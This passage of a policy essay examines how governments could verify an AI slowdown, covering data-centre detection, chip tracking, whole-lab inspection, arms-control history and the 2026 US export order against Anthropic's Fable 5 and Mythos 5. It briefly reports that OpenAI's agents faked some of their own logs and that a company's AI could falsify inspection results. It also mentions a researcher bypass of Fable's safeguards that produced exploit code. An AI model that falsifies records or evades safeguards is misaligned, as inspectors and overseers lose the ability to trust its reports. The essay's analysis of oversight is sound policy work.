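| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling equipment far too large for the building | 35 hours | 5 months |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on a hospital or hotel | 15 days | 4 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 5 months | 40 years |

Satellites seem to detect data centres well down to about 10 megawatts. A program that classifies satellite images found every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that this boundary comes from a single analysis, and intelligence agencies may do better. But a site with 1,000 chips, which could easily pass for a hospital in satellite images, could exceed the draft treaty's ceiling in about two weeks. A limit of 10^26 operations would be far easier to police,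 since the same site would need four years to reach it.

That advantage shrinks if developers can spread one training run over many small sites. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) warn that this kind of training makes hidden clusters harder to find, but they expect whistleblowers and records of who has held each chip to remain useful.

Electricity records have much the same limits as satellite images. Data centres, unlike offices, draw power steadily day and night, but so do cryptocurrency mines and some factories. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres in the world above 10 megawatts, which is few enough to check one by one, but a site that draws 0.1 megawatts is hidden among millions of ordinary commercial customers. The rival's utilities would also have to hand over their records, which a government running a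 secret project could falsify.

These figures are for sites that nobody has tried to hide. If a state does try to hide one, Koopmanschap and Barten think outsiders cannot rule out a secret site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think a site at the top of that range would be hard to conceal.

### Following the chips

A government can track AI chips starting at the factory. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced chips, only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors at a handful of sites could record nearly every new AI chip and follow it to a monitored data centre. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) considers this more reliable than looking for secret data centres.

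Chips that companies have already sold are a bigger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owned them. They think further work could trace many of the other 4.5 million but would still leave about a million unaccounted for. If each were as fast as an H100, a million chips would fill a dozen sites the size of Horinger. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't establish where it is. Epoch had located the facilities that house just 15% of the chips, although it was looking only for large facilities.

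China is trying to build its own chip supply chain, which foreigners could inspect only with Beijing's consent. Outsiders can still estimate the most it could produce. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as its domestic supply in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's. That makes a vast secret stock of Chinese chips unlikely, but a secret project needs only a small share of the chips China already has. Production figures also don't show how the chips are used. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot learn this without something like a "know your customer" scheme, in which sellers must identify their buyers.

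### Monitoring on the chips

Inspectors can monitor a known chip directly to find out what it is doing. Scher and Thiergart describe a way to check its location, in which servers at known places send the chip a signal and time its reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, the delay limits how far away the chip can be. The chip signs its reply with a secret key, but if the owner extracts the key, another device can answer in the chip's place.

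Checking what a data centre is used for is harder. One method is compute accounting, in which the owner records every job and inspectors rerun a sample of them in a data centre that both sides trust. The owner then shows that too few chip-hours are left over for a banned run. The difficulty depends on the limit. A centre with 10,000 H100s has 87.6 million chip-hours in a year. At 40% of peak speed, a run of 10^24 operations takes about 350,000 of them, or 0.4%, so inspectors would have to account for more than 99.6% of the chip-hours to rule it out. A run of 10^26 operations takes about 40%, so they would have to account for only a little over 60%. Low limits, which suit governments that are unsure about capabilities, are therefore the hardest to verify.

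Inspectors could also restrict the connections between groups of chips, leaving enough capacity to answer users' questions but too little for the groups to train a large model together. Scher and Thiergart think this needs only small changes to existing technology, while most of the other methods they reviewed need years of research. They also doubt that existing chips could withstand tampering by a determined state, so verifying an agreement signed soon would depend mainly on people.

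### Interviews and whistleblowers

People can reveal projects too small for any satellite to find. Developers came up with about half of the algorithmic innovations in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 using less computing power than eight H100 chips provide, according to a study cited in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026). Scher examined 28 ways to verify limits on research and concluded that whistleblowers and intelligence gathering would probably be the best ways to find secret projects.

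Scher estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of researchers are relevant to frontier AI, so there are fairly few people to watch. Governments could offer whistleblowers money, anonymity and asylum for their families. The US Securities and Exchange Commission already pays people who report financial crimes 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. Inspectors could also interview researchers, just as the Chemical Weapons Convention lets inspectors interview staff at chemical plants.

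No government can count on a whistleblower coming forward in time. For years after the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq hid parts of its nuclear programme and most of its biological weapons programme. Coe and Vaynman recount that outsiders discovered them only because Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family quarrel. Automated AI research will also reduce the number of potential witnesses. Scher points out that a secret project now needs both experts and chips, but may later need only chips. A few officials could then run thousands of AI agents, and very few people would know enough to report the project.

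### Whole-lab inspection

*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, an August 2026 guest commentary in AI Frontiers, argues that governments do not have to wait for new technology. It proposes whole-lab inspection, in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside the other country's frontier developers. The inspectors could walk around the labs and data centres, question employees, and read internal messages, work logs, code and records of chip use, but they would have no power to change anything.

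According to the commentary, most AI companies already record their employees' screens and keystrokes and keep logs of their experiments, so inspectors might need only permission to read them. These records would give inspectors information that satellites and chip records cannot. Inspectors could use AI to search for possible violations, then investigate the suspicious ones themselves. To limit automated AI research, for example, they would find the jobs that use the most computation, check whether any are for capabilities research, and restrict how long AI agents may work without a human. They could also measure how much a model improves in the later rounds of training.

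Scher notes that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, a precedent for stationing them in AI labs. The United States could begin whole-lab inspection with its own companies, slow them down and then offer China a reciprocal audit. Inspecting its own companies would give Washington the knowledge it needs to make accurate declarations, but it would not by itself convince Beijing, so the proposal also puts foreign inspectors in the labs. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open how the two countries would check each other's domestic enforcement.

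Since OpenAI's agents faked some of their own logs, inspectors would also need records that the models being inspected could not alter. If inspectors used a company's own AI to search for violations, it could falsify the results too. The commentary suggests using trusted outside AI systems instead, but both governments would have to trust them.

Whole-lab inspection also covers only the labs that inspectors know about, so a state could let them read everything at its well-known companies and train its best model at a secret site. The commentary relies on chip records, satellites and electricity data to find hidden labs, and Scher considers secret data centres the hardest part of the problem. Whole-lab inspection would be a strong system if the million untraced chips turned up in monitored sites.

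### What inspection gives away

Coe and Vaynman argue that states so rarely let each other look this closely because monitoring must be good enough to deter cheating without revealing so much that the monitoring state would rather use what it has learned to attack or start racing again. If τ_min is the lowest level of monitoring that deters cheating, and τ_max is the highest level that is safe for the inspected state, a deal that relies on inspections is possible only when τ_min ≤ τ_max.

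Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996, but it continued to obstruct inspectors. To be sure that Iraq was complying, inspectors had to enter Saddam Hussein's palaces and question the security office that had hidden the programmes. That office also protected Saddam, whom the United States was trying to overthrow, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States went to war in 2003.

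The trade-off depends on which other secrets inspectors might learn while seeing what they need to see. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be safer at civilian companies with no role in national security. Frontier AI developers no longer fit that description. *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (Goldstein, 2026) mentions reports that Anthropic had placed half a dozen engineers with the National Security Agency to work on offensive cyber operations. A Chinese inspector who could read all of Anthropic's internal messages might learn about those operations as well as about training runs.

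Inspections could also expose companies' secrets. Unlike a missile, a model can be copied by anyone with access to the file containing its weights. Training methods are even easier to take, since many are small ideas that a person can remember. The leading country would give away more than it learned. Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty would risk leaking sensitive information and that the United States would lose its technological lead.

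AI Frontiers replies that rivals can already steal these secrets. Employees move between labs and share breakthroughs on company chat systems, foreign governments can bribe or coerce insiders, and hackers can get in through networking software or tampered hardware. Scher agrees that company security is unlikely to withstand a well-resourced state, but adds that stolen methods may lag behind the frontier.

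If this reply is right, inspection would expose fewer new secrets, but it would still expose some. An inspector with daily access could learn nearly all of a lab's secrets as they appear, while a thief gets only some of them, often late. A company can also improve its security against thieves, but not against inspectors its government has ordered it to admit. If theft were as easy as AI Frontiers suggests, both governments would already know a good deal about each other's labs and would need inspectors less. They would still need some, because stealing a method proves that one project exists but cannot prove that there are no others.

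The damage also depends on whether the agreement lasts. While it holds, neither side can apply what it learns to a large training run. If it collapses, the country that was behind keeps everything its inspectors have learned, which gives the leader a reason to refuse the agreement at the start.

Negotiators can make inspections less damaging by limiting what inspectors see. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections for a ban on intermediate-range missiles, then realised it could not accept them itself. The INF Treaty of 1987 instead relied on narrower inspections, with a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving a Soviet factory was of a banned type without revealing the details of permitted ones. Both sides knew this arrangement might miss some violations.

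An AI agreement could start by excluding the weights from inspection, and they are not on AI Frontiers' list of things to inspect. For the code, Scher suggests something similar to the missile sensor, in which an AI system would read the code and report only whether it breaks the rules. Inspectors would need to be sure that the system examined all the code and that nobody had tricked it. A tool that both sides trusted to do this would make AI inspections much more acceptable, but neither government has one yet.

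### The objections from the Council on Foreign Relations

Goldstein, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations in June 2026, supports Anthropic's warning but doubts that anyone can meet its condition. Four of his five objections draw on Anthropic's own text: earlier verification systems took decades to build, AI is harder to monitor than missiles, a system would have to cover every serious developer in the world, and it would need the cooperation of chip designers and manufacturers. The fifth is that Anthropic never mentions China, which Goldstein thinks has shown interest in safeguards mainly to weaken the American advantage.

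Few projects can afford a frontier training run, and most of them are in the United States and China, so the number of developers is less of a problem than it sounds. The dependence on chip makers helps verification as much as it hinders it, because there are few of them to inspect. The objections about time and China are stronger. The two governments have opened a dialogue on AI but have announced no verification measures. Inspectors could start work before monitoring chips are ready, which would shorten the decades that verification is expected to take, but only if both governments let them in.

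### What happened in the Cold War

Arms control between the United States and the Soviet Union partly supports the premise. The two countries failed to agree on a freeze on strategic missiles in 1964, but in 1972 they signed SALT I, which froze the number of missile launchers. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to satellites, which by then let each country count the other's missile silos without permission. The parties also promised not to interfere with each other's satellites, and Scher notes that later treaties up to New START included the same promise. But SALT I limited launchers because those were what the countries could count by satellite. Both countries then fitted more warheads to each missile, much as developers under a cap on computation could keep improving their algorithms.

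To limit nuclear warheads, the United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia) had to let in each other's inspectors. Under START, signed in 1991, and New START, which took effect in 2011, an inspection team could choose a missile and count the warheads on it. The host could cover the warheads, so the inspectors learned the number without seeing the design. AI Frontiers argues that if inspectors could count warheads in Siberia, they can check work logs in Shenzhen. The treaties show that bitter rivals can admit each other's inspectors, but rivals might not let them read everything, since the covers were there to limit what inspectors could see.

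The access was also fragile. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its part in New START's transparency measures in 2023, a year after it invaded Ukraine, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*. Russia said it would stay within the treaty's limits. American satellites could still count its launchers, but not the warheads inside the missiles.

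The nuclear test moratorium of 1958–61 is the best evidence against the premise that a coordinated slowdown requires agreed verification. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had all stopped testing by early November 1958, without a treaty or inspectors, each on the understanding that the others would do the same. The pause lasted almost three years.

During the nuclear test moratorium that ended in 1961, aircraft could collect fallout and seismographs could pick up large explosions, so any test in the atmosphere would have been obvious. Small underground tests were much harder to detect, and preparations for new tests were harder still. The Soviet Union announced at the end of August 1961 that it would resume testing, exploded a bomb the next day, and set off the largest in history at the end of October. The United States detected the tests at once but was not ready to resume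 its own in the atmosphere until April 1962. An AI pause could end the same way if one side used it to prepare a large training run.

The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where the United States and the Soviet Union could detect each other's tests from outside the other's territory. It did not ban underground tests, partly because the two countries could not agree on inspections.

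The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, shows how a country can secretly break a treaty when outsiders can see very little. Biological weapons work looks much like ordinary medical research, and *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026) points out that the convention has no verification system. The Soviet Union signed it and then built the largest biological weapons programme in history, much of it inside a supposedly civilian pharmaceutical organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. American officials suspected the truth, but the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and the United States stayed in the treaty. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in 1989. Russia's president,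 Boris Yeltsin, admitted it in 1992.

President Nixon ended the American offensive biological weapons programme in 1969, before there was a treaty and without any means of checking on Moscow. The Soviet Union took advantage of this, secretly expanding its own programme for almost two decades while the Biological Weapons Convention restrained the United States. Anthropic fears the same outcome from an AI pause that nobody can verify.

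## Using emergency powers on undisclosed AI systems

A government can stop a dangerous model at home without an agreement with a rival. The third premise, that it cannot use emergency powers against a system it does not know exists, is too strong if read literally. A president with the right authority could forbid every training run above a certain size, and the ban would apply even to developers officials had never heard of. But officials can enforce a general ban only against projects they find, and to issue an urgent order to one company, they have to specify what it must stop.

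The premise also assumes that the government has suitable powers. In the United States, those powers are weakest against models that never leave the company.

### Three American statutes

Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024), in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, searched American law for powers the executive could use on frontier AI without waiting for Congress. Their most promising candidates included the Defense Production Act, the export control regulations and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). But they thought a robust system for tracking and licensing models would almost certainly need new legislation.

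The Defense Production Act dates from the Korean War. Schadlow's *Rebooting the Defense Production Act* describes its Title I as a way to skip the line. Under it, the president can make companies put national defence contracts ahead of other work, and can allocate scarce materials. The president only has to judge that this promotes national defence. To control how a material is distributed across the civilian market, the president must also find, among other things, that the material is scarce and essential to defence.

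Title VII of the Defense Production Act lets the government obtain information by demanding records, taking sworn testimony and inspecting premises. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, recounts that President Biden used it in a 2023 executive order to make AI companies report on training, safety tests and model weights. Some critics argued that this went beyond the statute. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, ending a requirement that had given the federal government a way to learn about unreleased models.

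Stopping a model under the Defense Production Act would be harder. Lawfare notes that Congress designed the Act's powers of compulsion for steel mills and tank factories, and the law firm Jones Walker says the allocation power has gone largely untested since the Korean War. The Pentagon threatened to use the Act against Anthropic in February 2026, but it wanted the company to loosen its restrictions on military use of its models. Most of the Act's powers were due to lapse on 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) describes new funding under the Act in October, but that does not show that a president can still compel a company.

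One section with no expiry date could help companies slow down together. If the president finds a possible direct threat to national defence, companies can make a voluntary agreement under government supervision and gain a defence against antitrust suits.

The Commerce Department can impose an export licence requirement on a single company by sending it an "is-informed" letter, without publishing a rule first. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that Commerce has regularly used such letters to block sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Transfers inside the United States can also count as exports. Under the deemed-export rule, giving controlled technology to a foreigner in California is treated as sending it to that person's home country.

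The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets the president block or regulate transactions in which a foreign country or national has an interest, but only after declaring a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes largely from abroad. An amendment exempts "informational materials", which might include a model's answers. Lawfare dismissed IEEPA fairly quickly as a basis for making companies submit models for vetting.

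| Law | What the executive can do | Finding it needs | Reach over training and internal use | Power to demand information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | Put defence contracts first; allocate materials, services and facilities | The step promotes national defence; more to control a civilian market | Perhaps, by taking computing power for other work | Yes, including inspections |
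| Export controls | Require a licence for a transfer or release | The technology is essential to national security, or there is an unacceptable risk of a listed misuse | Only if foreign staff or another transfer is involved | Yes, to enforce the controls |
| IEEPA | Block or regulate dealings with a foreign interest | A declared emergency over a largely foreign threat | Rarely | Yes, about dealings it covers |

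Suppose an American lab has an unreleased model that can do most of its AI research. Only American staff use it, on the lab's own chips, and nothing leaves the building. The president finds out and wants the lab to stop.

Export controls do not apply to an undisclosed model that is not being exported. The president could declare an emergency because foreign spies might steal the model, but the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) would cover only dealings with foreigners. Under the Defense Production Act, officials could demand a full account of the project. They could perhaps also order the lab to run so much government work on its chips that too few remained for training, though a court might question whether the government needed that work. Even with good visibility into the model, the government would have no clear legal power to stop it.

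### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The executive first used export controls to restrict access to a frontier model in June 2026. Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software.

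Officials knew the release was coming. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said the company had notified the government several times and nobody objected. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) adds that the US government and UK AISI helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch.

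Some officials were already worried. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the administration had approved a list of 111 organisations to get an earlier Mythos model, and that Anthropic then told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecoms company that the administration suspected of having ties to China. Citing the Washington Post, it also reports that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable came out.

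The new information came from Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. Amazon's researchers found a way around Fable's safeguards and told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding during a White House call about something else. Officials encouraged Jassy to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did the same day. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios.

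On Friday the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that at 1 p.m. officials gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat that they did not explain. David Sacks, a technology adviser to Trump, said that chief executive Dario Amodei refused and that the administration issued the order reluctantly, according to Fortune (2026). The order arrived by letter at 5:21 p.m. and required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, could use either model anywhere in the world. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it had cut off everyone by about 10 p.m.

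The two sides disagreed about how much the bypass revealed. Sacks said it made a cyber weapon usable, and Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that it opened the model's full hacking abilities. Anthropic called it a narrow trick that exposed routine defensive work. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models found the same software flaws. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable to write code demonstrating how to exploit one flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do that too, including its small Haiku 4.5.

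Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but outsiders who examined the evidence agreed with it. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta and read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of the research and found no risks beyond those that other public models already posed. Anthropic says that CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department, the same department that issued the order, later tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. The administration has not published evidence for its more alarming account, so the order was probably a mistake if its only purpose was to stop this bypass. It may also have reflected the older dispute about who could use Mythos.

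On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote again, allowing certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff to use Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. The government lifted the remaining controls four days later, and Fable 5, the version built for the public, returned on 1 July. Its new filter blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked harmless requests more often. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) found it unclear what Anthropic had changed to satisfy Commerce, particularly on access by foreigners.

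### Whether the order was lawful

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two provisions behind Lutnick's letter. One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, authorises interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets Commerce require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in listed countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials some factual basis for that concern, but knows of no precedent for using the regulation against every foreigner.

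The more basic problem is identifying what Anthropic was supposedly exporting. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes a model's weights, its outputs and access to the running model. Export law covers weights most easily, because they are the technology itself. But customers receive only answers from Anthropic's servers, never the weights, so a control on weights would mainly affect the company's foreign employees. Some outputs, such as instructions needed to build attack software, might count as controlled technology, but that would not obviously justify blocking every other answer.

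Lutnick's order went furthest by treating access itself as an export. Commerce had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the government's best reply, that access to a model might gradually give away the technology through distillation. Foreign companies can ask the model huge numbers of questions and train their own model on the answers. But the deemed-export rule exempts object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation may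 not make access to a model an export.

A customer with staff in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI told Herrera and Nolan that the order stood on "very shaky legal ground".

### OpenAI and GPT-5.6

The administration got a similar result from OpenAI without an order. Before releasing its next model, GPT-5.6, OpenAI had shown officials what the model could do. According to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026), the request to stagger the release came out of conversations with two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology. On 24 June Sam Altman told staff that the government would approve access "customer by customer" during a preview period.

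OpenAI released GPT-5.6 two days later to about 20 approved customers. According to O'Brien (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, OpenAI said that the model did not cross the company's own risk threshold and that this kind of government process should not become the long-term default. Representative Lori Trahan complained that appointees were choosing who got access with "No law. No process. No oversight."

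Officials saw GPT-5.6's abilities and intervened before its launch, whereas they knew about Fable's launch but acted only after hearing from other companies. The cases are some evidence that early knowledge lets a government act more smoothly, since OpenAI didn't have to withdraw GPT-5.6 from people who were already using it. But OpenAI had just seen the government shut down its main rival's best models. A person familiar with the Anthropic order told Axios that its ultimate effect was that companies "will not screw with the White House". OpenAI might have refused the same request a month earlier, before that order.

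An informal request also avoids the gap in the statutes. A president who learned of the hypothetical research model could ask the lab to stop, and the lab might agree for fear of an order against its other products. The president could not make this request without knowing about the model, so the possibility of an informal request supports the third premise better than the statutes do.

### Release and development

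Neither intervention required a company to stop training. Anthropic's American staff could lawfully keep using both models, and OpenAI's staff could use GPT-5.6 while customers waited for approval.

The Anthropic order may have slowed some research by accident. It barred the company's foreign researchers from Mythos 5 for two weeks and from Fable 5 for 18 days. Anthropic also sent senior technical staff to Washington and had others build a new filter. But withdrawing a model frees some of the chips that served its customers, and a company can use them for research. No published figures show which effect was larger.

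A longer ban could slow development by cutting off revenue. Anthropic had recently raised $65 billion, so it could survive the 18-day ban, but it might have delayed its next training run if the ban had lasted a year. Even then, a ban on sales could slow research only indirectly and would do nothing about a model the company never meant to sell.

### Amodei's proposals

Amodei had proposed a clearer power only days before the order, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. It compares frontier models to aircraft, which the US government can bar from flying until they pass safety tests. Every model above a compute threshold would undergo mandatory testing for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems, and automated AI research that could accelerate the other three. If the results showed unacceptable risk, the government could block or reverse the release. The testers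 could work for a government agency or for private organisations that the government authorises and inspects.

Under this plan the government could have acted against Fable, because hacking is one of the four risks. But it would have needed an outside assessment first, and Amodei also wants protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. An assessor who tried Amazon's technique on older models would probably have found within a day or two that those models could do the same things.

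The June proposal deals mainly with the release of models. Testing a model's ability to automate AI research could reveal that it was dangerous while it was still inside the company, but the proposed remedy is to block its public release. Amodei wrote that more aggressive measures might become necessary if models came to resemble nuclear materials more than aeroplanes.

By November Amodei wanted the law to cover development as well. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) names five principles for legislation. Companies would have to assess their models' risks, undergo tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also pace frontier development as a whole and set speed limits to stop full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems that then do the same. Amodei still considers a complete stop infeasible and undesirable.

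An evaluator embedded in a company could follow its research from week to week, see how much of it AI agents were doing, and notice if the company moved work to a system it had not declared. A limit on the pace of AI development cannot be enforced by testing finished models, but this kind of monitoring could help. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators voluntarily. Officials learn nothing from an evaluator who may only advise the company, so a law that relied on evaluators would have to specify when they must alert the government and who could then order a slowdown.

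Amodei runs Anthropic, which these rules would bind, and Sacks has accused the company of using fear to win regulation that suits it. Large developers can afford audits more easily than small ones. A high compute threshold would spare most small companies, but the accusation is a good reason for someone other than the developers to set the threshold.

### Can a government rely on announcements?

Critics of the idea that coordinated slowdowns require government visibility can point out that officials have acted without detailed knowledge of a lab's internal work. Anthropic announced in April that an unreleased Mythos model was exceptionally good at finding software flaws, and by June Trump had signed an executive order on reviewing models before release. The order against Fable came after a few phone calls.

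In both cases, though, a company had chosen to reveal the model. Amazon could test Fable because Anthropic was selling it, but could not have raised the alarm about a model that Anthropic kept for its own researchers. The prototype in OpenAI's July breach is a harder case because the public learned about it only after the attack. Announcements allow a government to act on some systems, but developers choose which systems to announce.

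### Mistaken orders

The Fable episode also suggests that a government with a little information can do more damage than one with none. Suppose one in ten reported bypasses is serious, and hurried reviewers flag 90% of the serious ones but also 30% of the minor ones. Out of 100 reports, they raise 9 correct alarms and 27 false ones, so only a quarter of their alarms are right. If careful testing cuts the false alarm rate to 5%, they raise 9 correct alarms and 4.5 false ones, so two thirds are right.

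An official might still reasonably act on the hurried review. An order with a one-in-four chance of being right is worthwhile if stopping a serious threat does more than three times as much good as a needless order does harm. That is easy to believe for a model that might help someone attack a power grid. The government can also lift a mistaken order, as it did here.

Better visibility reduces mistakes, so this objection is an argument for more of it. But officials also have to use what the testers learn. The government had taken part in testing Fable's safeguards, yet it acted on Amazon's report before establishing whether older models could do the same. Requiring the official who signs an order to first obtain a written assessment from CAISI would have delayed the order by a few days and might have prevented the shutdown.

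### Reasons to disclose less

Companies might also respond to such a power by telling the government less. Anthropic warned officials about Mythos, gave notice of Fable's release and let the government test it. It still became the first company to have its models shut down. Sacks blamed Amodei for coming to Washington in April and worrying everyone. According to Herrera and Nolan, Amazon's staff joked that their employer had "snitched". A company that saw this might run fewer tests or keep its best model to itself.

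A legal duty to report would help, but only if companies expect the government to discover what they hide. Suppose a block would cost a company 100, and there is a 30% chance that the government imposes one if the company reports its model. Reporting has an expected cost of 30. If the company conceals the model, there is a 10% chance that the government finds it, blocks it and adds a fine F, for an expected cost of 0.1 × (100 + F). Reporting is cheaper only if the fine is above 200, twice the cost of the block.

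If an embedded evaluator raises the chance of discovery to 25%, the expected cost of concealment becomes 0.25 × (100 + F), and any fine above 20 is enough to deter it. These numbers are invented, but the example shows why a power to block models works better alongside evaluators who do not depend on the company's own reports. Mandatory tests also help, because without them a company can avoid having to report a danger by not testing for it.

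So far Anthropic has responded by promising to share more. When the government lifted the controls, the company offered earlier access to its models and safeguards, prompt warnings about serious bypasses, and staff and computing power for government testing. But it made these promises to the officials who had just shut down its best models, so they are weak evidence of what a company would volunteer about a model nobody outside it knew existed.

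## Why the timing of government knowledge matters

Officials who learn of a dangerous model after someone has copied it have fewer choices than officials who knew of it before training began. The fourth premise is therefore that governments must know early, while they can still bargain, check or intervene. How early depends on which steps in AI development a government cannot undo.

### Steps that are hard to undo

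*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) lists 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, even if they later agreed that they should. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and assumes a treaty like the one Scher and colleagues drafted there, which centres on a compute threshold.

The 15 pathways fall into four groups. The first concerns hardware: governments could lose track of chips already sold, chip production could spread to more countries, or owners could learn to fool the monitoring on their chips. The second would make the threshold less effective, because developers might spread training across many small sites, improve their algorithms or find an entirely new method, and bans on such research might fail. In the third, a developer trains a catastrophically dangerous model, and the danger grows if the weights leak or the model can spread between servers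 without human help. The fourth is political: society may come to depend on AI, companies may lobby against limits, states may refuse inspections or be unwilling to punish cheating, and a war between the United States and China could end talks.

Barnett rates four of the 15 as reversible, six as difficult to reverse and five as almost impossible to reverse. Three of the four reversible ones are political. The five nearly irreversible ones are the two kinds of progress in AI methods and all three pathways that involve dangerous models. Governments can't make researchers forget an algorithm the way they can reverse a policy on inspections. This is a good reason for governments to learn early what labs are doing, though Barnett's hardware problems call for tracking chips, which doesn't require seeing any model.

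Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could cause a catastrophe, substantially help to build a model that could, or do either after someone modifies it. A model that automates AI research would qualify even if it contained no information about weapons.

If a company trains such a model and then decides to delete it, other states cannot confirm that every copy is gone. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Ordinary training also produces many copies, because developers run the weights on many chips at once and repeatedly save intermediate versions. Even with tamper-proof logs, someone with access to the hardware might recover the weights from physical signals that the chips give off, and the developer has the best access. OpenAI (2026) said in July that it had deactivated and encrypted the research model behind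 the Hugging Face attack, but a foreign government has only the company's statement as evidence.

Once a dangerous model exists, a government has to control who runs it, which is much harder than controlling who trains it. A frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips for training but only a few to run. Satellites can pick out a site with 10,000 chips but not one with only a few. The problem is worst for a model that is dangerous even as a single copy, such as one that can guide someone through making a pathogen. An automated research programme might use thousands of agents, which a few chips could not run, so governments that monitor large data centres would keep some control over such programmes.

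Barnett concludes that governments should act early because nobody knows when it will be too late. Researchers cannot say how many untracked chips would be too many, predict a model's abilities before training it, or measure whether a model could set off dangerous research by itself. But governments cannot decide how early to act if they don't know the deadline, and people could have used the same reasoning to demand action in any year since the field began. The reasoning supports inexpensive preparations much better than an immediate halt.

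### From first internal use to release

Claude Mythos Preview, the model whose hacking abilities Anthropic disclosed in April, gives an idea of how long a developer can have a model to itself. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model gives the date the company first let staff use an early version, after an internal review of whether the model behaved as intended. The date the US government got access is less clear. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026) reported in late April that Anthropic was still working with federal agencies to get them access, though some officials may have had it sooner.

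| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since first internal use |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic's staff can use an early version | 0 |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces the model and offers it to selected organisations | 42 |
| 23 April | Anthropic gives House committee staff a classified briefing | 58 |
| 28 April | Anthropic is still arranging access for federal agencies | 63 |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public | 105 |

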